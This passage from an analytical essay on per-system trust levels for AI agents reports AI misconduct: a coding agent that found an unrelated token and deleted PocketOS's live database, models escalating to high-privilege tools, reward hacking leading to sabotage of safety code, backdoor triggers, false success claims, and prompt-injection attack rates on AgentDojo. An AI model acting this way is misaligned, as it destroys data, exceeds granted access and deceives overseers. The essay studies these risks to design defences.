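The best-known benchmark series is τ-bench, from Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. One language model plays a customer, and the agent under test handles the request using a company's tools and following its written policies. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), OpenAI's gpt-4.1 completed 74 percent of retail tasks, 56 percent of airline tasks and 34 percent of telecom tasks. An operator who judged the model only by its retail results would have expected more than double its actual success rate in telecom.

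Newer models have closed most of that gap. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *XYEval*, ran five models on the same domains, with 50 airline tasks and 114 in each of the other two. They then repeated the tests with a customer who confidently suggests a wrong solution, such as upgrading to business class when an upgrade won't help. The simulated customer gives way if the agent pushes back. The scores are percentages:

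| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Airline, bad advice | Retail, bad advice | Telecom, bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0 | 85.1 | 97.4 | 44.0 | 58.8 | 94.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84.0 | 80.7 | 92.1 | 42.0 | 53.5 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.0 | 87.7 | 96.5 | 42.0 | 66.7 | 93.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.0 | 88.6 | 93.0 | 64.0 | 79.0 | 94.7 |
| GPT 5.5 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 87.7 | 52.0 | 78.1 | 76.3 |

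With ordinary customers, a record from one domain is a fair guide to the others. GPT 5.5's scores in the three domains are within 2.3 points of each other. When customers give bad advice, the scores differ more between domains. Gemini 3.7 Flash's score drops by less than 4 points in telecom but by 48 points in airline. An operator could not see this weakness in records from ordinary customers, because it appears only when a customer is wrong.

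The comparison is flawed, though, because Wu and colleagues used different bad advice in each domain. In telecom, the customer usually suggests a transfer to a human agent, which may be easier to resist than an upgrade. The results show that a model can be robust in one setting and fragile in another, but the domain itself may not be the cause.

### How difficulty affects the comparison

A model can score very differently on two sets of similar tasks because one set is harder. AutomationBench, by Shepard and Salimans, has a simple set and a main set of workflows, both based on the same sort of office work. The small model Haiku 4.5 completed 97 percent of the simple set, which gives explicit instructions, but 1.5 percent of the main set, which includes irrelevant records and overriding business rules.

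Sierra's banking domain is similarly hard. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) gave agents 97 banking tasks and a library of 698 documents that contain the bank's policies and mention some of the tools the agent needs. The average task draws on 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge* page, GPT-5.5 passes 37.4 percent of the tasks, compared with the 88 to 90 percent that Wu and colleagues measured in the older domains. In independent tests reported on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page, the best model scored 51.3 percent.

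Searching the library is only part of the difficulty. When Shi and colleagues gave agents the right documents at the start, the best model at the time still passed about 40 percent of tasks. The remaining difficulty came from applying policies that interact with each other and with the state of the account.

To separate difficulty from the question that matters for premise 2, an agent's result on a system can be split into three parts:

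score(*a*, *s*) = strength(*a*) + ease(*s*) + fit(*a*, *s*)

Strength is how good the agent is in general, ease is how easy the system is for agents in general, and fit is how much better or worse this agent does on this system than strength and ease would predict. If fit were always zero, premise 2 would be mostly wrong, because an operator who knew that payments were 20 points harder than queries could estimate an agent's score on payments by subtracting 20 from its score on queries. The more fit varies, the less an operator can learn about an agent's performance on one system from its record on another.

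Some benchmarks suggest that agents' scores vary across domains mostly because some domains are easier than others. *OfficePrism* (2026) tests agents on office work in seven domains, and average scores range from 80.7 percent for human resources to 51.6 percent for project work. The domains rank in almost the same order whichever software framework runs the models. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), all 16 models do worse on customer support than they do overall.

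In the same results, the best model still varies by domain. Gemini 3.8 Flash leads CRM-Agent-Bench overall but comes first in only one domain, retail. Inkling Small NVFP4 is best at travel tasks, and GPT-5.6 Luna is best at managing IT services.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) lists failure rates for ten models in five domains, with 20 trials of each task, which is enough data to measure how far performance carries over from one domain to another. Retail is the easiest domain for all ten models, but the hardest domain varies by model. Claude Opus 5 fails 50.0 percent of the time in travel and 34.2 percent in auto insurance. GPT-6 Astra fails less often in travel, at 44.1 percent, but much more often in auto insurance, at 53.5 percent.

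Across the ten models, results in auto insurance and consulting have a correlation of 0.90, so a good result in one is a strong sign of a good result in the other. The correlation between retail and travel is only 0.06, so a model's retail result is almost no use for predicting how it will compare with other models in travel. Retail's correlations with the other four domains are all below 0.4, while those four all correlate above 0.5 with one another.

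Ten models are a small sample, and retail failure rates vary less than the others, which tends to weaken correlations. The figures also compare different models, whereas the furniture company wants to know about one agent. Even so, they suggest that reliability carries over between domains to varying degrees, and that the easiest domain is the worst predictor. An operator who promotes agents for their work on an easy system, such as a reporting database, may therefore be relying on weak evidence.

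Performance can vary just as much between similar actions. In *EmailBench* (2026), Sonnet 4.5 passed 8 of 9 tasks that involved managing email folders and 2 of 12 that involved writing to a calendar. The samples are tiny, but the 95 percent confidence intervals do not overlap (52 to 99.7 percent for folders and 2 to 48 percent for the calendar). Both kinds of task change something, so the difference isn't due to reading being easier than writing.

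### Resistance to attack

An agent's record might carry over better for security than for skill, because a model that ignores hidden instructions in emails may also ignore them in bank statements. AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, tests this in four simulated settings: a bank account, Slack, a travel-booking service, and an office suite of emails, calendars and files (called "workspace"). Each test pairs a user's task with an instruction an attacker planted in the data. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent does what the attacker wants.

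Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, report these rates, in percent, for three models without any added defence:

| Model | Banking | Slack | Travel | Workspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43.1 | 88.6 | 21.4 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.8 | 64.8 | 15.0 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.7 | 40.0 | 35.7 | 18.8 |

Qwen3.6-35B is 11 times as likely to obey an attacker in Slack as in the office suite. A combined score can hide this difference, depending on how it weights each system. The version of AgentDojo that *SecOPD* (2026) uses has 949 pairs of tasks, 560 from the office suite and 105 from Slack. With those weights, 17 percent of attacks on Qwen would succeed overall, although nearly two in three succeed in Slack.

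Task difficulty also complicates these comparisons, because an agent that can't complete anything can't complete the attacker's task either. *AutoDojo* (2026) leaves out the office suite because its documents are so long that agents in a preliminary test completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9 percent of cases. This difficulty probably explains part of GPT-4.1's 35.0 percent rate on that suite, since Hempel and colleagues found that it finished only 27.9 percent of its users' tasks under attack. Qwen finished 76.2 percent, so its low rate looks more like real resistance. The attackers' goals also differ between settings, and the Slack figures are based on only five goals.

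Several 2026 models resist the standard attacks almost completely. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two models on 20 attacks each in the banking setting, and neither followed any. In *GRAD* (2026), DeepSeek Flash followed one attack out of 70, in Slack. These rates are too close to zero to reveal differences between domains, and the samples are too small to rule out such differences. With no successes in 20 attacks, the upper bound on the true success rate is 14 percent. For DeepSeek Flash in banking, with no successes in ten runs, it is 26 percent. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can adjust the wording until something works.

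### Reputations built on cheap sales

Online marketplaces have long faced a related problem. A seller can collect hundreds of good ratings by delivering phone cases honestly, then take payment for an expensive camera and never send it. If the marketplace counts every sale equally, the seller's rating barely moves. In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (2009), Reid Kerr and Robin Cohen tried this and other ways of cheating on several proposed reputation systems. The attacks succeeded, even though each was only a sequence of honest and dishonest sales. Kerr and Cohen argued that designers had tested their systems against sellers who cheat at random, while real cheats choose when to do it.

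The finance agent could follow the same pattern as the dishonest seller without intending to, if its operator promotes it on a pooled record. The operator starts it on low-value work, so its expensive mistakes come after the promotion.

Deliberate cheating makes the problem worse because a cheat waits until a payment is large and supervision has loosened, whereas honest mistakes fall on payments more or less at random, so reviewers have some chance of catching an early, small one. The cheat can also be an outsider rather than the agent. A dishonest supplier could send clean invoices for months and hide an instruction to the agent in one only after the company has stopped checking payments.

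Keeping a separate record for payments prevents an agent from gaining permission to make payments through its record on queries, but a supplier can still build up a history of small, correct payments before attempting a large fraudulent one.

### Faults that follow the agent everywhere

So far, most of the evidence favours keeping a separate record for each system. The main evidence against this is that some faults come from the model itself and affect everything it does.

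Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave malicious or harmful answers, such as claims that AI should enslave humans, about 20 percent of the time. The original GPT-4o never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class, which suggests that it came from the deception rather than the code.

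Others have reproduced the result with different training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40 percent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters.

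Both groups set out to teach the model bad behaviour. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, examines a way it might arise by accident. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to pass automatic tests without doing the work, such as making a program exit before the tests can fail, then trained it on real coding exercises where these tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, other kinds of misbehaviour increased too. When asked to work on the code of an AI safety project, it tried to sabotage the project in 12 percent of runs. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the spread of misbehaviour by 75 to 90 percent, even though the cheating continued.

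None of these experiments measures how often commercial models have such a fault. But they show that misconduct in one kind of work can be evidence about all the others, and an operator who relied only on premise 2 would ignore that evidence.

A model that behaves well in one kind of work may still behave badly in another. Anthropic's researchers tried to correct a misbehaving model with ordinary safety training based on conversations. It then behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. It gave misaligned answers about 50 percent of the time with the trigger and less than 0.1 percent of the time without it.

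Changes to the model are a more ordinary source of general faults. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. If a company's agent ran on the updated model, the agent's earlier record would have been earned with a different version of the model.

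An update can also change a model's behaviour unevenly. In Wu and colleagues' results, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 27 points higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash when telecom customers gave bad advice, but both models scored 42.0 percent with airline customers. An operator who tested the newer model only on telecom might have concluded that it no longer had a weakness to bad advice. When an agent's model changes, Schachter's system raises the uncertainty of the agent's records because the records come from a different model.

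### Raising levels locally and lowering them everywhere

An agent's success on one system tends to be weak evidence about how it will do on others, but some faults affect its work everywhere. This suggests that good work on a system should raise the agent's trust level on that system only, while signs that the agent is compromised or deceptive should lower the maximum level it can hold on any system.

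A calculation with invented numbers shows why one deceptive-looking action should affect trust more than one clean action. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the finance agent has a general fault. If it does, 20 percent of its actions in some kind of work look deceptive. If it doesn't, 0.1 percent look deceptive by coincidence. After one deceptive-looking action, the chance of a general fault rises from 1 percent to 67 percent, because 0.01 × 0.20 is about twice 0.99 × 0.001. After one clean action, it falls only to 0.8 percent.

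Many clean actions together can be strong evidence that an agent has no fault, but only in work where the fault would show. If a faulty agent behaves normally when it queries the reporting database, 600 clean queries don't change the chance of a fault.

The agent's effective level on a system is the lower of the ceiling, *G*, and its own level there, *L*, so the ceiling can reduce the effective level below *L* but never raise it above *L*. Raising *G* therefore has no effect on a system where *L* is lower. If the agent's level on the payment system is too low to release a payment, six months of good forecasts on another system won't change that, even if they raise *G*.

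A trust scale might have four levels. At level 0, the agent has no access. At level 1, it can only read, and a person checks its output before anyone uses it. At level 2, it can also make changes after a person approves each one. At level 3, it makes changes without approval, and staff check a sample afterwards.

The finance agent has level 3 on the reporting database and the supplier records, level 2 on the payment service, and a ceiling of 3. It follows an instruction hidden in an invoice and replaces another supplier's bank details. An employee finds the change in the daily sample. The company lowers the ceiling to 1 while it investigates. It also lowers the agent's own level on the supplier records to 2, because sampling nearly missed the change. Within a week, the company removes the instruction from the agent's memory, tests the agent again and raises the ceiling back to 3.

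| System | Effective level before | During the investigation | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting database | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Supplier records | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment service | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Without the ceiling, the agent would have kept its access to the payment service while the attacker's instruction was still in its memory. If the agent had one trust level across all systems, the company would have had to either leave it at a lower level on the reporting database, where it had done nothing wrong, or restore its earlier level on supplier records, where the company no longer trusted it at that level.

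The rule depends on telling general faults from local ones. A wrong total in a forecast should affect only the agent's trust level on the reporting database. A falsified log entry or a credential found on an unknown machine should lower the ceiling. Many cases are less clear. Claiming success after a failure looks like deception, but Shepard and Salimans found that leading models did this in most of their failures. If every false claim lowered the ceiling, almost any mistake would restrict the agent everywhere. A more practical trigger is a false claim the agent had evidence against, such as reporting a payment as sent after the payment service returned an error.

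The operator should lower the ceiling when the agent acts on a hidden instruction. If the agent doesn't act on it, the operator should block the text, keep a record of it, and leave the ceiling unchanged. If the ceiling fell whenever a hidden instruction reached the agent, anyone who could send the company an invoice could shut down its finance agent.

False alarms cause more disruption as the number of systems grows. If an agent works on 30 systems and each has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in a given month, there is a 26 percent chance that at least one false alarm lowers the ceiling everywhere that month. The operator can limit the disruption by matching the response to the evidence. Strong evidence, such as a stolen credential, could lower the ceiling to 0, while weak evidence could lower it to 2, so the agent keeps working but a person approves its changes.

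### Slow promotion on rarely used systems

Separate records build slowly on systems that an agent seldom uses. At six payments a week, the finance agent would need about ten weeks of clean payments to bring the upper bound on its failure rate below 5 percent, and 50 weeks to bring it below 1 percent. To match the 0.5 percent bound that it reached for queries in a week, it would need 598 clean payments, which would take nearly two years.

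Rules that discount old evidence can make promotion impossible. Under Schachter's scheme, if a record goes a week without an update, the software multiplies α and β by 0.95 every day until the next update, though neither can fall below 1. Suppose the furniture company paid its suppliers in one monthly run of six payments. The record would lose about 70 percent of its α between runs. Even if the agent never made a mistake, its record would level off at about Beta(8.7, 1) just after each run. Its uncertainty would then be 0.21, so it would never reach the 0.15 it needs to act alone. A company might want that outcome for payments, but it should choose it deliberately.

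Partial pooling is a compromise between separate records and a single one. The operator starts each new record from what is typical of the agent's work elsewhere, but gives that starting point limited weight. Instead of Beta(1, 1), the record starts at Beta(*κm*, *κ*(1 − *m*)), where *m* is the typical success rate and *κ* is the number of observations the borrowed evidence counts as. A very large *κ* amounts to full pooling, and the smaller *κ* is, the more the estimate depends on the agent's results on the new system.

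The operator can estimate *κ* from how much success rates vary between systems, because the variance of this distribution is *m*(1 − *m*) / (*κ* + 1). If the company's agents succeed 90 percent of the time on a typical system, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, then 0.09 / (*κ* + 1) = 0.01, and *κ* is 8. The payment record would start at Beta(7.2, 0.8). After six clean payments it would be Beta(13.2, 0.8), and trust would be 0.94.

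Its uncertainty would be 2/14 = 0.143, low enough for the agent to act alone under Schachter's thresholds. The borrowed evidence cuts the number of clean payments required from 12 to 6. This may be acceptable for correcting suppliers' phone numbers, but it is hard to defend for releasing money. The operator could use borrowed evidence to decide how closely to supervise an agent at first, and still require a minimum number of checked payments before it acts alone.

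Some records are also better guides than others. In the ten-model comparison, results in auto insurance predicted results in consulting well, while results in retail were a poor guide to everything else. The furniture company would probably learn more about how the agent would handle the payment service from its edits to supplier records, or from other agents' payments, than from its 600 report queries.

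## How the damage from an error differs between systems

An agent's record helps its operator estimate how often the agent will make mistakes, but the operator also needs to know how much damage each mistake will do. According to premise 3, that damage varies so much between systems that an agent could deserve different trust levels on two of them even if it were equally reliable on both.

### The same error rate on two systems

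Suppose the furniture company grows until its finance agent runs 10,000 report queries and releases 200 payments a month, and gets 1 percent of each wrong. A wrong query costs $2 in employee time to spot the odd total and rerun the query. A wrong payment costs $5,000. If an agent takes *n* actions with error rate *p*, and each error costs *c*, the expected loss is *n* × *p* × *c*.

| | Actions per month | Errors at 1% | Cost per error | Expected monthly loss |
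|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report queries | 10,000 | 100 | $2 | $200 |
| Payments | 200 | 2 | $5,000 | $10,000 |

For payment errors to cost only $200 a month, the error rate *p* would have to satisfy 200 × *p* × 5,000 = 200, which gives *p* = 0.02 percent, or one wrong payment in 5,000. At 200 payments a month, that is about one every two years. The company could hardly verify such a rate, because bringing the 95 percent upper bound down to 0.02 percent would take about 15,000 error-free payments in a row, or more than six years.

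Supervision is a more realistic way to reduce the loss, and its value also differs between the two systems. Suppose a reviewer spends five minutes on each action, costs $30 an hour and catches 90 percent of errors. Reviewing the payments would cost $500 a month and save $9,000, while reviewing the queries would cost $25,000 and save $180. If the company had to supervise both systems equally closely, it would either waste money reviewing queries or take a large risk on payments.

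These figures depend on someone noticing a wrong total before acting on it. If a wrong forecast led the company to turn down a profitable order, an error in a query could cost as much as an error in a payment.

### What sets the cost of an error

The $5,000 in the example combines several things that an operator should estimate separately.

Systems differ in how large a single loss can be, which an average may not show. If most payments are for a few hundred dollars but one a year is for $400,000 of timber, an error in that payment might bankrupt the company. An operator who could not survive the worst case should set the trust level with that case in mind, or cap the amount of each payment.

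Another is whether anyone can reverse the action. The main European law on this is *Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), known as PSD2. Under the consolidated text published by the European Union (2025), a payer generally cannot revoke an order once the bank has received it, and the money normally has to reach the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day. If the payer supplied the wrong account number, the bank counts as having paid correctly. It must make reasonable efforts to recover the money, but it may charge for them if its contract allows this. In the example, the furniture company would have to recover 98 percent of the money from wrong payments to bring their cost down to that of wrong queries.

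Checking a payment before it is sent is therefore more useful than trying to recover it afterward. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer a check of the recipient's name on euro transfers, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). This check could stop a payment to an attacker's account that the agent has saved under a real supplier's name, if the agent or a person acts on the warning.

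The damage also depends on how many actions the agent takes before anyone notices the mistake. If the agent saves a wrong account number for a supplier it pays weekly, and the supplier complains after a month, the error causes four wrong payments. On other systems, an agent can repeat a mistake much faster. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* concerns a developer's allegation about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At that speed, an operator who reviewed a sample of the agent's work each day would find the mistake only after the files were gone.

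Finally, the loss may fall on someone other than the company. The furniture company bears the cost of a wrong forecast, but if the agent exposes salary data, much of the harm falls on employees. A company that counts only its own losses will trust the agent too much on systems where errors harm other people. The furniture company usually can't pass a payment loss on to its bank. A proposed replacement for PSD2 would entitle customers to a refund when a fraudster impersonates their bank, but Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) describes this as a right for consumers, so it wouldn't help the furniture company.

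### When reading is the costly case

An agent that can only read a system can still do lasting damage by leaking confidential data. The company can correct a wrong total and might recover a payment, but it can't undo a leak of its prices to a competitor or of its employees' salaries. Ranking systems only by whether the agent can change anything on them, as the example might suggest, would miss this risk.

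Even a very unlikely leak can add more to the expected loss than ordinary query errors do. Suppose a leak of the company's customer prices would cost $500,000, and one query in 500,000 caused such a leak. At its current 10,000 queries a month, the company could expect a leak about every four years. The expected loss would be 10,000 × 0.000002 × $500,000 = $10,000 a month, as much as the company expects to lose on payments. It would probably have no leaks in the first year, so its records would show no sign of the risk.

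A leak also requires a way for data to leave the company, such as an email or a link. An agent that can only read data and show its results to authorised staff is much safer than one that can also send messages.

The objection doesn't refute premise 3, since errors still do far more damage on some systems than on others. But the operator has to rank systems by the damage an error could do, and a database that nobody can edit may rank near the top. The potential damage can also vary within one system. Invoice dates and salaries may be in the same reporting database, which is why the finance agent's permissions exclude the salary tables.

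### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental businesses manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept the database on Railway, a cloud hosting company.

The most detailed account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage. It looked for a token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to send Railway a single delete command. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

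Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses where customers reach a service. He writes that he had no idea it could also delete volumes, and he calls every Railway token "effectively root", meaning it allows everything. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's head of solutions, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, counters that Railway offered narrower tokens, but this one was the broadest kind, with access to the whole account. He concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

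Railway's documentation supports part of each account. Railway's *Public API* lists account tokens, workspace tokens and project tokens, and a project token works in only one environment of one project. Crane was therefore wrong that nobody could restrict a token to one environment. But the page describes these three types only by the resources they cover, and mentions no way to allow one operation and forbid another. OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access on a user's behalf, is the exception, because its permissions depend on what the user approved. According to a reply to brezzy1337, a user on Railway's forum, an OAuth token needs an administrator's permission to delete a service, while personal tokens bypass that check.

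The loss mostly affected PocketOS's customers. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental companies to collect cars, and the companies had no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old, so he restored that and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the missing data by April 27, apparently in full. Railway confirmed the recovery to Live Science, in *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

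Crane published a statement in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. Live Science cautions that an agent generates such statements from patterns in its training data and the conversation, so this one is poor evidence of why the agent acted. The statement does show that instructions against destructive commands were not enough to stop the agent.

### Whether a separate level would have helped

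A per-system level that existed only in a policy document or the agent's instructions would not have prevented the loss, because Railway checked the token and it was valid.

A trust level backed by a restricted credential might have helped, but only if the agent had been unable to read other, less restricted tokens. PocketOS could have given the agent a project token for the staging environment, and Railway should then have refused a command to delete a live volume. However, the agent used a token it had found that Crane had created for another purpose, so a limit on its own credential would not have prevented the deletion.

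A narrower token for the domain work might not have saved the database either. If the domains belonged to the live service, even the narrowest project token for the job would have covered the live environment. That token would have had no limit on operations, so it could presumably have deleted the volume too. To prevent the deletion, PocketOS would have had to keep the token where the agent couldn't read it, or Railway would have had to offer one that could only change domains.

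Railway's dashboard delayed volume deletions for 48 hours, but deletion commands sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway has since extended the delay to those commands (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). An agent with too much access can still delete a volume by mistake, but the owner now has two days to undo it.

This weakens the case for relying on levels alone. For a deletion, a recovery period may cost the operator less than maintaining a finer set of permissions, and it also protects against people's mistakes. It doesn't help with leaked data, and it is less useful for payments that suppliers expect on time. Operators also can't count on recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a case in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season, leaving the show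 unable to air.

### Agents that choose stronger tools than they need

The PocketOS agent used a powerful credential after an ordinary step failed. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents do this when a weaker tool would be enough.

One study used 544 simulated scenarios in eight areas, including business, databases and infrastructure. Each scenario has a task and six tools, three with low privileges and three with high privileges. In one, a user asks the agent to enroll a student in a biology course. The agent can submit an ordinary enrollment request or use an administrator's tool that bypasses the checks. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that every tool could complete the task alone, so the agent never needed a high-privilege tool.

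The first call to each low-privilege tool returned a temporary error, such as a connection failure, but a second call worked. High-privilege tools worked immediately. The agent had up to five turns. Yang and colleagues counted a violation if it used a high-privilege tool before trying all three low-privilege ones.

Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30 percent of scenarios. The table gives results for six models. The overall rates for the first four are calculated from the published results for each type of risk.

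| Model | All scenarios | Business | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% | 0.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 9.2% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 13.2% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 32.9% | 46.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 47.4% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 61.8% | 64.3% |

Most of GPT-5.2's violations came after errors. It chose a high-privilege tool at the start in 5 scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. An operator who tested it only when every tool was working would have missed most of these violations.

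Yang and colleagues also tried to correct the behaviour by adding instructions to prefer low-privilege tools and to retry at the same privilege level before escalating. This reduced the violations, but less so once tools started to fail. Ordinary safety training was no more dependable. It cut one Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, but the model's use of excessive privileges rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. The model had learned to refuse harmful requests, which is a different skill from choosing a low-privilege tool for a harmless request.

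Training aimed directly at the problem worked better. The researchers showed models examples of careful tool choice, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with low-privilege tools. After this training, Qwen3-8B still used more privilege than it needed in 27.0 percent of scenarios, down from 64.9 percent, with little change in its general abilities.

The rates probably don't apply directly to companies' agents, because the scenarios were simulated, every weaker tool failed at first, and real tools are rarely so interchangeable. Newer models may also do better. But even when the average rate is low, a single error can do serious damage. Claude 4.6 Sonnet had the lowest rate of the eleven models, yet the agent that deleted PocketOS's database ran on Opus 4.6, a model from the same family.

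The agent had access to all six tools in each scenario. An operator can withhold the stronger ones to avoid relying on the agent's choice.

### Enforcing a level outside the model

If an operator writes "you have read-only access" in an agent's instructions, that sentence is just part of the model's context, and the model may ignore it or an attacker's hidden text may override it. To limit the damage reliably, the operator has to use other software that blocks forbidden actions regardless of the model's output.

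The simplest measure is a separate credential for each system. The furniture company can give its agent one credential for reading the reporting database and another for editing supplier records. An attacker who steals the first gains no access to the supplier system. This works only if the agent's process cannot read anyone else's credentials, including old tokens in developers' files.

The company can also make each token valid for a single named recipient. In OAuth, an authorization server issues tokens to software that needs access. An extension called resource indicators lets the software specify which system it needs to reach when it requests a token. The authorization server writes that system's name into the token as its audience, and any other system should reject the token. Another extension, token exchange, lets software trade a token for a new one with a different audience and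 fewer permissions. The new token can identify both the employee who made the request and the agent acting for them.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools, uses resource indicators in its authorization rules. An MCP client must name the server for which it wants a token, and the server must reject tokens issued for other recipients. If that server needs to call another service, it must get a separate token, for example through token exchange, instead of forwarding the one it received. Without these rules, a malicious or compromised tool server could use the token an agent sent it to access other services with the agent's authority.

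The rules cover servers that an agent reaches over the web. A tool server on the user's machine normally takes its credentials from its local environment, so an agent that can search the machine may find them. Railway's web-based MCP server avoids leaving tokens on disk, and Abdelwahab writes that these tokens are short-lived and cover only the projects the user selects.

An audience restriction doesn't control what the agent does on the intended system. If a token names the payment service and allows payments, the agent can still use it to pay the wrong supplier. The third measure is a gateway like the one in AWS's scheme, which checks each call against the agent's level before passing it on. The agent must not be able to bypass the gateway. The PocketOS agent sent its command straight to Railway, so a gateway that covered only its official tools would never have received the call. An operator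 can prevent this by keeping the credentials in the gateway and blocking direct connections from the agent's machine.

### One payment from request to release

An employee asks the finance agent to pay a $5,000 invoice from a timber supplier. The agent's process holds one token, which identifies it to the company's gateway and works nowhere else.

1. The agent asks for the invoice. The gateway confirms that the agent may read the reporting database and exchanges its token for one that names the database, allows it to read invoices and expires in five minutes. The database checks the token and returns the invoice.

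2. The agent asks for the supplier's bank details. The gateway gets a second token, which names the supplier records and allows only reading, because this step requires no edits.

3. The agent proposes the payment. Its level on the payment service is 2, so a person has to approve each change. The gateway holds the call and shows an employee the supplier's name, the account number and the amount.

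4. The employee approves. The gateway gets a third token, which names the payment service, and forwards the call exactly as the employee saw it. The payment service checks the token and releases the money.

Now suppose the invoice contains a hidden instruction to send $50,000 to another account, and the agent obeys it. If the agent contacts the payment service directly, the request fails because the agent has no token that the service accepts. If it goes through the gateway, the request waits for an employee, who can see that the amount doesn't match the invoice. An attacker who stole the database token from the first step could read invoices until the token expired but could not make a payment with it.

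The employee can still approve a bad payment without looking closely. The checks would also pass a payment to an attacker's account if someone had already put that account number in the supplier's record.

### European payment law as a precedent

European law already separates permission to read a bank account from permission to pay from it. PSD2 lists account information and payment initiation as distinct services. A bookkeeping app that shows a company its balances provides the first, and one that starts a transfer from the company's account provides the second.

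The directive sets separate conditions for each service. European Union lawmakers evidently thought that even reading account data could cause harm, because Article 67, *Rules on access to and use of payment account information*, requires an account information provider to get the user's explicit consent. It also forbids the provider from requesting sensitive payment data or using what it reads for any purpose other than the service the user requested.

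Article 66, as reproduced by Better Regulation, requires the payer's explicit consent for a payment and forbids the payment initiation provider from ever holding the payer's money. If a payment started by the provider fails or goes through incorrectly, European Union rules require the payer's bank to refund it first. The provider must then compensate the bank if the provider was at fault. The provider also has the burden of proving that its part of the transaction worked. The refund doesn't cover payments that went wrong because the payer supplied the wrong account number.

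PSD2 remains in force, but its replacement is close to adoption. According to The Paypers, the Council of the EU adopted its position in October 2026, and the European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for December 14. If Parliament approves the package, most of the rules will apply from late 2028 or 2029. According to TechSpot's *EU strikes deal on new payment rules*, the agreed package still lists account information and payment initiation as separate services. Banks will also have to provide a dashboard where customers can see and withdraw the access they have given to outside providers. An operator with many agents could use a similar list of what each one may do.

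The precedent supports giving an agent separate authority to read and to pay, but the directive's separation applies only to outside providers, so it doesn't protect a company that gives its own agent a full bank login. The directive also divides authority by action within a single bank account. An operator who gave the agent one trust level for the whole account would lose the distinction between reading and paying.

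## Whether a whole system is too coarse a unit

Premise 4 requires the actions inside one system to be similar enough for one trust level to suit them all. They often aren't on the systems where mistakes do the most harm, such as a bank account, where reading and paying call for different levels of trust.

### Different risks inside one system

The furniture company's payment service releases money and reports the balance of each account. A per-system level works here only because it already has separate settings for reading and writing, so the company can let the finance agent read balances freely and require approval for payments.

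The supplier records are harder, because two edits to the same record can carry very different risks. Suppose that each month the agent changes 400 phone numbers and addresses and 20 bank account numbers, and gets 1 percent of each group wrong. A wrong phone number costs $10 to sort out. A wrong account number leads to four wrong payments of $5,000 each before the supplier complains. Review costs $2.50 per edit and catches 90 percent of errors.

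| What a person reviews | Cost of review | Expected loss from errors | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $4,040 | $4,040 |
| Every edit | $1,050 | $404 | $1,454 |
| Only changes to bank details | $50 | $440 | $490 |

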